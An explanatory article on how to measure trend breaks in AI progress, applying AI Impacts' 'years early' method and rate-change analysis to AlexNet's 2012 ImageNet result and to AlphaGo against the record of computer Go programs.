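# Trend breaks in AI history: AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, image generators and ChatGPT

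## What counts as a trend break and how its size is measured

A trend break occurs when a measured series departs from its earlier course. Six advances in artificial intelligence between 2012 and 2022 have a reputation as sudden jumps. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. AlphaGo beat professional players of the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. Two of the advances came in 2020: GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, followed in 2021 and 2022. The chatbot ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and its user numbers grew unusually fast. Whether any of these advances was a trend break depends on which series is measured and how well anybody knew its earlier course.

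All six use neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths, example by example, to improve the program's outputs. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a system. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems.

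People who argue over whether a result was sudden often mean different things by the word. Some mean that the new point on a graph sits far above the line through the old ones. Others mean that the result surprised them. Someone who last looked at a field five years ago will be surprised by five years of steady progress, but that surprise is hardly evidence of a break in the trend, because it comes from not following the field. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, an essay on how advanced AI might arrive, attributes much of the dispute to confusing terminology. It defines continuous progress as progress roughly in line with what extrapolation from the past would have predicted, which corresponds to the first meaning.

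Expert surprise is better evidence than public surprise, though perhaps not by much. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Miles Brundage wrote in March 2016 that people had put a lot of emphasis on experts who thought AlphaGo's win was a decade away. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, and the specialists he had heard from disagreed. People can also be surprised when a trend continues exactly as predicted, because extrapolating scores doesn't tell them what a system with a given score can do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this the great trouble with extrapolation.

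### Counting the years

One way to measure the size of a trend break is to count how many years earlier a result came than the previous rate of progress implied. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, used this measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which examined 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to superconductors.

The calculation starts with the choice of a metric, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly an improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

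Next comes the past rate. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the rate is the average progress between the first and last points of some stretch of earlier data, with no line of best fit. The researcher picks the stretch. If a series was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the sensible rate for a result in 1992 may be the rate since 1967. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else. The rest is arithmetic:

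> years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that has been gaining 2 units a year and stands at 600 units. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the development came 95 years early. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms, so that equal percentage gains count equally. If the 2 units a year were the latest pace of an exponential trend (a third of one per cent a year), the climb from 600 to 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the development would have come about 81 years early.

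Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, some jumps that stand out on a graph do not count. If a century passes with no progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, that progress is zero years early.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of 100 years or more "large". It does not report discontinuities of less than 10 years. It also leaves out any point with fewer than two predecessors, since there is no prior trend to compare it with. Finally, a researcher judges whether the past trend was clear enough that the new point lies outside any plausible continuation of it. If so, AI Impacts calls the discontinuity "robust". Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities in its collection are robust.

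The ten-year bar suits bridges and ships better than AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best systems approach the top score. This ceiling limits how many years ahead of the trend a result can be. If the best score on a test marked out of 100 rose from 20 to 40 in two years, a perfect score one year later would be only five years early. Failure to reach ten years is therefore weak evidence that an AI trend was smooth.

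### A jump or a new pace

A trend break can raise a series once without changing its growth rate, or it can change that rate permanently. The two invented series below each gain 2 points a year until 2014.

| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Lasting change in rate | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 54 |

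In 2015 both series gain 12 points, which is six years' progress in one, so both are five years early. Their figures are identical until 2016, so no statistic can tell them apart before then. AI Impacts therefore starts a new, faster trend only after two surprising data points in a row. The 2015 jump also raises the average rate since 2010 to 4 points a year, so the second 12-point gain in the lower row is only two years early.

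Historical cases often combine a jump with a change in the rate of progress, so measuring only the jump can miss most of what happened. The superconducting material YBa2Cu3O7 arrived in 1987, 140 years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' estimate, and the yearly rise in the record temperature for superconductivity then went from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft of 1956 was only 19 years ahead of the airspeed trend, but the yearly gain in record speed went from 16 miles per hour to 129 around that time.

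The usual statistical test for such a change fits separate lines before and after each candidate date, then checks whether two lines fit much better than one. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems' research judgement with that of human experts, used a version that requires at least three models on each side of the break, so it cannot detect a break at the newest point or two. The paper found a clear change in December 2025 in one of its measures and no significant change in another. However, *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, given enough data, tests of this kind also report a break when the true curve speeds up smoothly.

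Ho and colleagues tried a similar method on simulated AI progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that had none. On real data, which combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the yearly gain was 1.95 times as large. Because false alarms were so common in the simulations, this finding needs support from other evidence, and Ho and colleagues recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

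Measuring a change of rate also requires a baseline, and there are two defensible ways to set one. AI Impacts updates the past trend as each point comes in, which helps show whether someone following the data closely should have been surprised. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue for a baseline from a fixed period, because a steady acceleration raises a moving baseline and a break might never register, however fast progress becomes. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company's capability score had risen at 2.7 times the baseline rate since its best model of the previous November, and at 3.3 times that rate since its best model of February.

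### Where the number misleads

The most common problem with AI data is a short past record. Suppose a benchmark's best score was 20 one year and 22 the next, and each figure could be off by a point. The true gain was then anywhere from 0 to 4 points. If the score rises 12 more points the following year, that result is five years early at the measured rate of 2 points a year and two years early at 4 points a year. At a rate of 0, the calculation has no answer. The contest that AlexNet won was only two years old, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* describes the shape of the earlier curve as "entirely ambiguous". Long records with gaps can have the same problem. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years early, and AI Impacts suspects that this is because data on still earlier machines is missing.

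The choice of scale matters nearly as much. Suppose an error rate falls from 40% to 30% in one year and to 15% in the next. Measured in percentage points, the second fall comes half a year earlier than it would have at the first year's pace. On a logarithmic scale, where halving the error always counts the same, it is about 1.4 years early, and on the reciprocal of the error (one divided by the rate) it is three years early. AI Impacts considers percentage points the least plausible of these scales, since a fall from 50% to 49% should be easier than one from 2% to 1%. Its figure for AlexNet ranges from three to six years depending on the scale. The assumed curve can matter even more. Royal Navy warships show up to eleven discontinuities in size between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, which steepens faster than exponential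 growth.

A benchmark score can appear to jump ahead of its trend even when capability is rising steadily. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped function of underlying capability. The score barely moves while the test is too hard, climbs quickly in the middle and flattens near the top. On a simple S-shaped curve, capability that rises by one equal step a year could produce scores of 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%. The last score would look about two years early against a straight-line trend, but slightly late against an exponential one.

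A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains how this can happen with a model's overall prediction error during training. Individual skills may each appear abruptly, but because they do so at different times, the total error declines steadily.

A flat past trend can make the year count very large, because the formula divides by the old rate. When that rate is close to zero, almost any gain counts as centuries of progress. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years early in AI Impacts' series of the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years early in the series of the tallest structures standing at the time. The two figures differ because the past trends differ. The same effect can occur in AI when every system scores near zero on a benchmark for several years until one can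 do the task. In such cases the year count is good evidence that a long stagnation ended, but it doesn't reliably show how big the advance was.

Contests held every year or two make steady progress look like a series of steps. The formula accounts for even steps by subtracting the time between rounds, but it works less well when participation is uneven. In a field that improves by 6 points a year, with a contest every second year, the first two winning scores might be 40 and 52. If the strongest group skips the third round, a weaker entry might win with 56. The strong group might then return and win the fourth with 76, exactly where steady progress would have put it. But the past rate calculated from the first three rounds is only 4 points a year, so a 20-point gain after two years appears to be three years early. Outsiders also can't tell whether a gain between rounds came in one week or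 accumulated over the whole gap. AI Impacts dates progress to the end of such a gap.

### Allowing for inputs

All of this treats the past trend as though time alone had produced it. An input-adjusted trend is the trend an observer would expect after allowing for changes in computing power, data, money and staff. Brundage argued for using such a trend to judge AlphaGo, because its largest version used far more hardware than any earlier Go program he knew of and its team was also larger. He thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from what he called the "appropriately-adjusted trend", partly because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

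A jump can disappear when the trend is adjusted for compute, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a capability score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute and 3 points a year from better methods. Compute has been growing tenfold every two years, so the score has risen 8 points a year. A company then spends heavily and, one year after the last record, trains a system with a thousand times the compute. The score rises 33 points, which puts the system about three years ahead of the unadjusted trend. The adjusted trend predicts the same 33 points, 30 from compute and 3 from methods, so the system is exactly on time and the break is in the trend in spending. The adjustment can also reveal a break. A system that made the usual 8-point yearly gain with no extra compute would be well ahead of the adjusted trend, which predicts only 3 points from better methods.

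Real adjustments are much less exact. Ho and colleagues assume, as in the example, that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, and they estimate the strength of that relation from three families of Meta's LLaMA language models. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Across the three families, though, the possible values range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, so an adjustment based on them is just as uncertain. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* instead holds performance fixed at AlexNet's level and tracks how much compute later systems needed to match it. Adjusting for staff and money is harder still, because nobody has a comparable curve for how much an additional researcher adds to a score.

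Anthropic's rules for deciding when AI has begun to speed up AI research, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, require that the rate of progress double and that automation, rather than more staff or compute, could plausibly explain the doubling. Anterola and colleagues note that a break in the compute trend could account for a break in progress, but they would treat a large acceleration as grounds for more safety measures whatever its cause.

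## AlexNet and image classification, 2012

AlexNet became known through the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. Each team wrote a program to name the object in a photograph by choosing among 1,000 categories, from stingrays to cowboy boots. In 2012 the organisers gave the teams 1,281,167 labelled images for training and 50,000 for checking their work. They scored the programs on 100,000 images whose labels they kept secret, so nobody could tune a program to the answers.

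The images came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs from the web. Paid online workers voted on whether each label was right. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues rechecked 1,500 of the test images and found five wrong labels (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The main score was the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Five guesses are fairer than one because a photograph may show several objects but has only one label.

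The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. Their programs first turned each small patch of an image into a list of numbers. One popular method, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes across the patch. The programs then combined these lists into one long description of the image, and a fairly simple classifier, the only part that learned from the labels, matched descriptions to categories. A team from NEC Labs America and two universities won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%. Xerox Research Centre Europe came second that year with 33.6% and won in 2011 with 25.8%.

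In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network under the team name SuperVision. People now call the network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, one of the three. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that still used hand-designed features.

### What AlexNet changed

AlexNet was a deep convolutional network, a type of network that slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Because each filter is the same at every position, the network has far fewer connections to adjust than one that links every unit to every pixel. AlexNet learned its filters from the raw red, green and blue pixel values of the labelled images, so nobody had to design them.

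Convolutional networks were decades old by 2012, but training a large one on full-sized photographs had required too much computation. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight trainable layers and 60 million parameters, the numbers set during training. The researchers split the network across two consumer graphics cards (GPUs) because one had too little memory. GPUs suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. Training took five or six days and about 90 passes through the images.

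AlexNet also used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Older networks used units whose output flattens out when the input is large, which slows learning. In a trial on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the older units.

With 60 million parameters, the network could memorise its training images without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to counter this. The first, data augmentation, creates extra training images by altering the originals. Random crops and mirror images made the training set 2,048 times larger, though the new images overlapped heavily, and the researchers also varied the colours. The second, dropout, was then a recent technique. It switches off each unit in certain layers with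 a probability of one half at every training step, so no unit can depend on particular others being present.

Some smaller refinements each contributed little. A network with half as many filters in most layers, small enough for one graphics card, had a top-5 error only 1.2 percentage points higher. Leaving out a step that evens out signal strength between filters also raised the error by 1.2 points. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2% on the 2012 images, so it could have lost either refinement and still beaten the runner-up easily.

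The winning 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five such networks. The 15.3% often quoted as AlexNet's result also includes two networks that Krizhevsky and colleagues had first trained on a full ImageNet release, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Both figures are correct, but 16.4% is better for measuring a trend because those five networks were trained only on the images that every team received. The usual comparison of 15.3% with the runner-up's 26.2% slightly overstates the method's advantage on equal data.

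Without AlexNet, the runner-up would have won with an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winning 25.8%, so the older methods had stopped improving on this contest. The 2012 test may have been somewhat harder, though, since the organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog. Chance accounts for almost none of the gap between first and second place. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.04% to 16.80% for AlexNet's error and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up's.

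### Three to six years early

The table shows AI Impacts' calculation on each of its three scales. The reciprocal of the error is the average number of images a program labels per mistake.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, % | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 |
| Halvings of the error since 2010 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.782 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 0.654 ÷ 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 |
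| Images per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these figures to three, four and six years, all below its ten-year threshold. Using 15.3% would raise them to about 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, still below the threshold.

The calculation is fragile because the past rate is a single year's gain, which depended on which teams entered. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and four in 2011. If the NEC team had not entered in 2010, the Xerox team would have won with an error of 33.6%, the gain to 2011 would have been 7.8 points, and AlexNet would have been about two months early on the plain error scale. If the Xerox team had not entered in 2011, the lowest error that year would have been 31.0%, worse than in 2010, and there would have been no past progress to measure against. A small change in a score can also push the result over the threshold. If the 2010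 winner's error had been 27.2%, one point lower, AlexNet would have been ten years early on the reciprocal scale.

The organisers also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and added the dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the results comparable because the contest stayed the same size. The organisers later published the labels for the 2010 images, so newer methods can be compared on the same test. On those images the best error was 28.2% in the contest and 25.7% in work from 2011, and Krizhevsky and colleagues reached 17.0%. By the same arithmetic, AlexNet was 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years early on the three scales. The changes in categories therefore explain little of the jump. On an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, Krizhevsky and colleagues also cut the best published top-5 error from 60.9% to 40.9%.

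A longer record than ImageNet's would help more than further corrections to it. PASCAL VOC, a similar contest, began in 2005, but its programs had to recognise only 20 kinds of object and its 2010 collection had fewer than 20,000 images, so its scores can't be joined with ImageNet's errors in one series. VOC could at most show whether the older methods had been improving steadily before 2010.

Human performance gives a rougher measure of progress. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without practice classified between 74% and 89% of the images correctly, with a median of 81%. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat that median. AI Impacts dates the earliest attempts at image classification to about 1998, so AI took about 14 years to reach the level of an unpractised person and only three more to reach that of a practised one.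 The 1998 date is a guess, and early systems worked on much simpler images, but the comparison suggests that progress was faster after 2012 than before.

### A faster trend after 2012

The later contests show much more clearly that the pace had changed. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The 2015 result comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015), whose ResNet network won that year.

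| Year | Winner | Top-5 error, % | Fall in points | Halvings in the year | Extra images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 3.1 | 0.91 | 13.1 |

From 2012 to 2015, the error halved about 0.73 times a year on average. AlexNet's figure of 0.65 is in line with the years that followed and five times the previous year's. On this scale, 2012 looks like the first year of a faster trend. If AlexNet had been a one-off jump and the old pace had resumed, the winning error in 2015 would have been about 12.6%.

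The case for a lasting change in the rate of progress is stronger than the case for an isolated jump. On the reciprocal scale, progress was still speeding up in 2015. In percentage points, 2012 looks more like a one-off, because the error rate fell about twice as much that year as in any later year, though the average fall was still larger after 2012 (4.3 points a year) than before (2.4). But percentage points are a poor guide here, since no program could have kept cutting 9.4 points a year from an error rate of 16.4%.

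If the error had kept falling by the same proportion each year as it did from 2010 to 2011, it would have needed 22 years to go from 25.8% to 3.57%. It took four, so ResNet arrived 18 years ahead of that trend. This estimate depends on a baseline of only one year. If the Xerox team's 33.6% is used as the starting point for 2010, the lead shrinks to three and a half years. Even then, the old pace was only 0.38 halvings a year, and the pace after 2012 was nearly twice as fast. The change of rate is therefore easier to defend than any particular number of years.

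Progress sped up partly because more people were working on the problem. The first three contests attracted 21 teams in all, compared with 24 in 2013 alone and 36 in 2014. Most of the newcomers built on AlexNet's approach and found that deeper networks worked better. ResNet had up to 152 layers. Before it, adding layers beyond a certain point had made networks worse even on their own training images. In a test by He and colleagues, a plain network with 34 layers got 28.5% of its first guesses wrong, compared with 27.9% for one with 18 layers. They then added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, so that those layers only had to learn a correction to it. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

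Progress was slower on a related task in which the program also had to draw a box around the object. AlexNet won that contest too, with an error of 34.2%. The winning error then fell to 29.9% in 2013 and 25.3% in 2014, or about 0.2 halvings a year. There is no earlier rate to compare this with, because the task had only one earlier round, with two entries.

The main series ends soon after ResNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error reached 2.25% in 2017 and the organisers then retired the classification contest. From 2015 to 2017 the error fell at a rate that would halve it only about once every three years. By then the programs had beaten the usual human benchmark of about 5%, but that benchmark comes from one person, who had an error of 5.1% after practising on 500 images. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error of 12.0%.

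### Precursors and surprise

Neural networks were improving quickly on smaller image tasks before 2012, which gave people who followed those tasks some warning, but a list of contest winners would not show this progress until the networks beat older methods. A group at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, was training convolutional networks on graphics cards by early 2011. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard tests, including error rates of 0.35% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories.

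The group won a traffic-sign contest later that year with an error rate of 0.56%, while people averaged 1.19% on the same images. The best entry without a neural network made six times as many mistakes as the group's. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the group, gives both error rates.

Stronger evidence came in February 2012, when *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported an error of 11.21% on CIFAR-10, down from a previous best of 18.50%. That was a 39% reduction, compared with AlexNet's 36% reduction relative to the 2011 ImageNet winner. The paper also described a network trained on 938,679 images of handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories, which had an error of 6.5%, compared with 10.01% for the best earlier method. So neither the use of graphics cards nor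 the number of images and categories was new with AlexNet. AlexNet added success on large, cluttered photographs, in a contest that the field followed closely.

Krizhevsky and colleagues cited both papers. Most vision researchers seem to have expected less of neural networks. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that most of the field believed vision systems had to be carefully designed by hand. They recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account, and it includes no forecasts for the 2012 contest. Researchers' actions are better evidence. The teams in second and third place in 2012 both used hand-designed features, and a year later the great majority of entries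 were deep convolutional networks. Such a quick change by so many specialists suggests that the result surprised them.

The surprise and the trend break therefore had different causes. The winning scores broke from their earlier trend because neural networks overtook the previous winning method. Many researchers were surprised because they had not taken neural networks' earlier successes with digits and traffic signs as a sign that they could also work on ordinary photographs. Someone who had could reasonably have expected a neural network to win eventually, but could not have predicted when from the 2010 and 2011 scores.

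### Compute or better algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) give the most detailed estimate of how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better methods, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected results for more than a hundred image-recognition models and fitted a formula to the share of images each model labelled correctly with its first guess. The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training images. It also lets the same compute and data count for more each year, to represent better algorithms.

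The credit each factor receives depends on the order in which one changes them, so Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all possible orders. Between AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet, which trained on the same number of images, they attribute about 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger recent model, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. After the first few years, compute thus became more important relative to algorithms.

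Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. OpenAI's earlier estimate, for AlexNet's level of accuracy, was 16 months. They show that such estimates depend heavily on the chosen accuracy. In their model, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and less than one month at 88%. A higher target makes algorithms look more important because older methods might never reach it with any realistic amount of compute.

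The percentages also make the two factors look more separate than they are. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network and cut its error by more than half without using more compute or data. But a small transformer, a newer design that does well in large models, performed poorly with the same tiny amount of compute. Some algorithms are useful only when compute is plentiful, so the gains from them are due partly to the algorithm and partly to the compute.

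Russakovsky and colleagues separated the effect of data from the other factors more directly, on a third contest task in which programs had to find every object in a picture. The winning score nearly doubled, from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. When teams ran the same method with more training images, the score rose by about one to four points. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the rest to better algorithms, but their comparison does not rule out that more compute also helped.

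None of these estimates divides up the 2012 jump itself. Erdil and Besiroglu measure progress from AlexNet onward and assume that algorithms improved at a constant rate, so their method could not detect a break in that rate. AlexNet clearly depended on cheap compute. Cireşan and colleagues found that well-written code for graphics cards ran 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code on a standard computer. If the same ratio applied to AlexNet, training one network without graphics cards would have taken one and a half to three years. A trend adjusted for inputs might therefore have made AlexNet look less early, but only if it accounted for how neural networks improve with compute. The contest scores could not be used to estimate that improvement, because no large deep network had entered before 2012.

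## AlphaGo and computer Go, 2015–2016

Programmers had been writing Go programs for 47 years when AlphaGo appeared, so computer Go has a much longer record than ImageNet. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. More than 40 million people play it, according to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the announcement from DeepMind, the AI company that built the program.

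Go is hard for computers because there are so many possible games. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The number of possible games of that length has about 360 digits in Go and 124 in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and then judge the position with a formula. Researchers doubted that anyone could find a good enough formula for Go.

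The ranking system for Go players also works for programs. Amateur ranks count down from about 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. A weaker player can receive handicap stones, which are free moves at the start, with roughly one stone for each amateur rank of difference. A program's strength can therefore be judged by its rank on a public server such as KGS, or by the handicap it needs to beat a strong player.

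### The record before AlphaGo

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades and that faster hardware accounted for around half the gain. Progress was much less regular from year to year. In the Ing Challenge, a series of prize matches against teenage trainees that ended in 2000, the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three years.

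The early data are also poor, because results depended partly on who was playing. People who understood a program's weaknesses could beat it despite a very large handicap. In 1997 Handtalk, then the leading program, beat two of three trainees who each gave it 11 stones, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. A year later, a human player gave a program 29 stones.

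Progress was especially slow just before 2006. The Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that the best programs were then about as strong as an average amateur. From about 2000, faster processors had helped chess programs search deeper but had done little for Go programs.

In 2006, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method builds a tree of possible continuations and judges a position by simulating many quick, partly random games from it to the end. It runs more of the later simulations on moves that have led to more wins. A faster computer can run more simulations, so hardware began to matter again. Grace found that doubling the number of simulations added roughly 100 Elo points, though the gain shrank with each doubling. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between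 two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. A player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of games.

The programs then improved quickly. Zen, a Japanese program, held a KGS rank of 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). After that, progress nearly stopped. Silver and colleagues give 6 dan as the highest KGS rank that either Zen or Crazy Stone had reached by the time of their 2015 tests. Matches against people show a similar pause. According to *Computer Go*, an encyclopaedia article, Zen beat a top professional in 2012 and Crazy Stone beat another in 2013, each with four handicap stones. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost an even match to a 6-dan amateur.

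Neural networks arrived in computer Go at the end of 2014, when two groups trained convolutional networks to predict expert players' moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey described theirs in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). They argued that people rely on pattern recognition in Go, but existing programs barely used it. Their network predicted 44.4% of expert moves. It played its top prediction each time, without looking ahead, and won 86% of games against GNU Go, a program from before Monte Carlo search, as the Chess Programming Wiki records. Against the stronger program Fuego, it won only 12%.

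The other network came from a group that included several people who later developed AlphaGo. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that it predicted 55% of expert moves and beat GNU Go in 97% of games. It also matched a tree-search program that examined two million positions per move. It won 11% of games against Pachi, a strong free program running 100,000 simulated games per move.

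By late 2015 other teams had combined such networks with tree search. Brundage describes the best version of darkforest, by one or two Facebook researchers, as a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016. Even before DeepMind announced AlphaGo on 27 January, anyone who followed these programs could see that the pause was ending.

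### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to guide a tree search. The policy network picked out promising moves, which narrowed the tree. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search could evaluate it without playing the game to the end.

DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the Go server KGS. The network predicted 57.0% of their moves. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and was trained to favor the moves that led to wins. After a day of this, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against the Go program Pachi.

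The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same final result, so a network that learned from whole games could memorise the results. Its average error was 0.19 on games from its training set and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on new games.

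During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations before each move. Each simulation started from the current position and went down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest score:

> score of a move = average result so far + bonus
>
> bonus ∝ policy network's probability for the move ÷ (1 + number of earlier visits)

The bonus first steered the search towards moves that an expert might play. As the search visited a move more often, the move's bonus shrank and its average result counted for more. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it with both the value network and one fast simulated game (a rollout), and averaged the two results. It then updated the averages for every move on the path. After the last simulation, AlphaGo played the move that the search had visited most.

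Silver and colleagues found that the original policy network, which imitated human players, worked better inside the search than the stronger copy trained by self-play. They suggest this is because people choose from a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play training had focused the copy on a single best move.

### Results and ratings

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games (99.8%) against other Go programs. When it gave one of them, Crazy Stone, four handicap stones, it won 77% of games. In October 2015, a distributed version, which spread the search over many machines, played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. It won all five formal games and three of five informal games with less thinking time. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

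Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's strength on different hardware. CPUs are general-purpose processors. GPUs, the graphics processors also used to train AlexNet, run AlphaGo's neural networks.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
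| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| AlphaGo, distributed (played Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Fan Hui's rating was 2,908, so AlphaGo on a single machine with eight GPUs was already about his equal. The scale is anchored to his rating, but only ten games link him to the programs. The estimated gap between AlphaGo and rival programs is more reliable because it also draws on many games between programs, including handicap games.

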